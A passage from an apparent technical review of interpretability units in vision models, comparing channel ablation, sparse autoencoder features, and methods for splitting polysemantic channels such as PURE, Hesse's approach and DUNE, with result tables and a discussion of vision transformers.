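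However, a random direction is a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 channels, it typically gives each channel a weight of about 1/16, so removing it takes away only about 1/256 of what the bed channel contributes. The experiment doesn't show that channels are better than carefully chosen directions, or that every network concentrates class information in channels to the same degree. Adding batch normalisation to the AlexNet left its accuracy about the same, but removing single channels then did less damage to the worst-hit class.

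### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can learn better directions from labelled concepts, as Fong and Vedaldi did, or without labels. The most common method without labels is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations at one position as a sum of a few learned directions. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, uses the form

zₖ = max(0, wₖ · (x − b) + βₖ)

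x̂ = b + sum over features of zₖ × dₖ

Here x is the list of activations at one position, after rescaling, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each feature k has a direction dₖ of length 1 and a coefficient zₖ, which is never negative. The list wₖ determines what the feature responds to, while dₖ determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts these lists and the constants b and βₖ to minimise

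loss = average squared difference between x and x̂ + λ × sum of zₖ

The penalty (λ = 0.001 in Li's experiments) pushes most coefficients to zero. There are usually more features than channels, so each feature can specialise. In one of Li's settings, an average of 76 of the 3,072 possible features were active at each position.

To ablate a feature, one subtracts zₖ × dₖ from the activations at every position and runs the rest of the network. To picture it, one can use dataset examples or activation maximisation, with zₖ as the target. An extremal mask could also apply to features. Writing e for the reconstruction error x − x̂, the masked activations would be

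x′ = b + sum over features of mₖ × zₖ × dₖ + e

Keeping the error e may make a small set of features seem sufficient, because e still carries evidence for the class. But dropping e may change the network's output before the experimenter has removed any features.

Sparse autoencoders can find features that are missed when channels are examined one at a time. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies them to the early layers of GoogLeNet, where researchers had already found a family of channels that detect curves. The autoencoders revealed more curve detectors, which filled gaps in the family. *SALVE* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder on a ResNet-18 classifier to find features that are consistently active for a class, then uses these features to guide changes to the network's weights.

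But the features depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer, differing only in their random starting point, and paired each sampled feature with its closest counterpart in each of the others. Li then ablated the two features in each pair separately and compared how the output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. The tests used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision transformers that turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use.

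| Model and layer | Features | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

No pair passed when the second autoencoder's directions were random, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. But in two of the three settings, most ablations did not closely match the effect of ablating the corresponding feature in another autoencoder. So a claim that the model uses feature 900 may hold for one training run of the autoencoder but have no counterpart in the next.

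*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with random ones on CLIP. Some trained features had clearer meanings, but the difference was not always sharp, and many trained features in two of the four layers remained ambiguous.

### Splitting a channel by its inputs

Another approach keeps the channels and splits only those with several meanings. Like Hesse and colleagues' test, it assumes that different meanings reach a channel through different inputs.

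*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) takes the 100 images that activate a channel most, calculates how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to the activation, and groups the images by these contributions. In a ResNet-50, this separated one channel's images into lipsticks and wild boars. Measured with CLIP, these groups were more coherent than groups based on the layer's own activations. The method assigns a new image to one of the groups, but it doesn't create separate channels that an experimenter could ablate.

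Hesse and colleagues split a channel with two meanings into new channels. Suppose a channel computes 2p + 3q + r before its ReLU, where p comes mainly from clocks, q mainly from cauliflower, and r from both. Their method builds three channels, 2p + r, 3q + r and r, and gives the third a weight of −1. The total is still 2p + 3q + r, so the network's output stays the same. Across all the polysemantic channels they found in the layer, each new channel had on average 114% or 125% of the original activation on images of its own class, and −9% or −21% on images of the other. The method needs class labels and handles two meanings at a time. Some cauliflower remained faintly visible in the image generated for the new clock channel.

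*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels and for the third channel. The method groups the strongest activations by their inputs, chooses the number of groups from the data, and divides the shared weights equally. The example would become 2p + r/2 and 3q + r/2. The paper compares DUNE with sparse autoencoders on a late layer of DINOv2, replacing the layer's activations with each method's reconstruction and measuring classification accuracy. The coherence score measures how similar a unit's most activating inputs are to one another.

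| Units | Accuracy | Variance reproduced | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 84.3% | 100% | 36.2 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 77.6% | 47.8% | 19.3 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 84.3% | almost 100% | 22.6 |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 82.9% | 90.3% | 56.9 |
| DUNE | 84.3% | 100% | 64.9 |

Each autoencoder lost accuracy or had less coherent units than the model's own neurons, and the basic one did both. DUNE's reconstruction is perfect by design, because the parts of each neuron always add up to the original. This would be true even if the parts were meaningless, so the coherence score is more informative. DUNE's drawbacks are that parts of different neurons may duplicate one another and that most parts are slightly active on most images, which makes it harder to tell which ones matter for a given image.

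### Do the new units predict the output better?

Ablating a unit with one clear meaning doesn't necessarily have a predictable effect. In the most relevant comparison, Bağcı and colleagues tried to remove one object from the captions of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images. They asked the model whether the image contained, for example, a cake, and used gradients to find the units that contributed most to a "yes" answer. They then pushed these units to negative values and checked whether the new caption left out the cake but kept everything else. At several rates of successful removal, DUNE's units preserved more of the other content than the original neurons or four kinds of sparse autoencoder did.

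This supports the view that splitting units makes interventions more specific. But pushing a unit to a large negative value is a stronger change than ablation, and a caption is a different output from a class logit. For convolutional classifiers, Hesse and colleagues measured the activations of their split channels but not the accuracy after removing one. One could test this by ablating only the cauliflower part of channel 1660 and checking whether accuracy falls on cauliflower but not on digital clocks.

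A fair comparison of features and channels also has to account for their size. An autoencoder with eight features per channel divides the layer into smaller pieces, so removing one feature will usually do less damage and affect fewer classes than removing one channel, whatever the features mean. A study could compare sets of features and channels whose removal changes the activations by the same amount. It could also fit Shah and colagues' linear model to random ablations of each kind of unit. If features are the better unit, the sum of their separate effects should more accurately predict the effect of removing several together.

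### Units in a vision transformer

A vision transformer has no channels in the convolutional sense, but several of its parts could take their place. Each block reads the tokens and adds to them. Within a block, attention heads move information between tokens, then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. The MLP's hidden units are the neurons.

In a vision transformer, neurons are the closest equivalent of channels. Each produces one value per token, and arranging these values by patch gives a two-dimensional map. A non-linear function also acts on each neuron separately, as the ReLU does on each channel. The numbers in a token, known as residual dimensions, can form a map too, but no such function acts on them individually. There is less reason to expect a single residual dimension to mean anything, so sparse autoencoders are a more natural choice. An attention head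 is a larger unit because it writes to many residual dimensions, and ablating it removes a whole operation.

The reasoning behind ablation, random controls and sufficient sets applies to all these units. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) looks for sets of connections that support each ImageNet class, and reports near-perfect accuracy for a standard vision transformer with fewer than 10% of its connections intact. The choice of replacement value transfers less well, because many transformers use a smooth function instead of a ReLU, so exact zeros are no longer common, and because the residual dimensions can take either sign. Zhou and colleagues ran their rotation experiment only on convolutional networks, so it is not evidence that a transformer's neurons are privileged.

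Activation maps are also harder to interpret, because attention mixes information from the whole image into every token. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the patches where a feature is active are often not the ones that cause it to be active. One feature seemed to detect open mouths but also required eyes and a nose. Inserting the patches chosen by their causal method into an image restored the feature's activation better than inserting the patches where it had been strongest.

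### The case for staying with channels

Channels have the advantage of being fixed by the model, so two laboratories that study channel 466 of the same GoogLeNet are studying the same thing, which is not true of feature 466 in two autoencoders. Channels also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. For language models, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that small circuits can be found among a model's own neurons, without learned features.

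Polysemanticity also doesn't invalidate an ablation result. If zeroing channel 1660 lowers the clock logit, the classifier relies on that channel for that logit on those images, whatever else the channel responds to. The mistake is to name the channel after one of its meanings and assume the name holds for other images. Channels are therefore a sound default for measuring reliance, but explaining what the network relies on may require other units. A reasonable procedure is to find the important channels by ablation, check whether the same kind of input activates each one across classes, and split only the channels that respond to different kinds.
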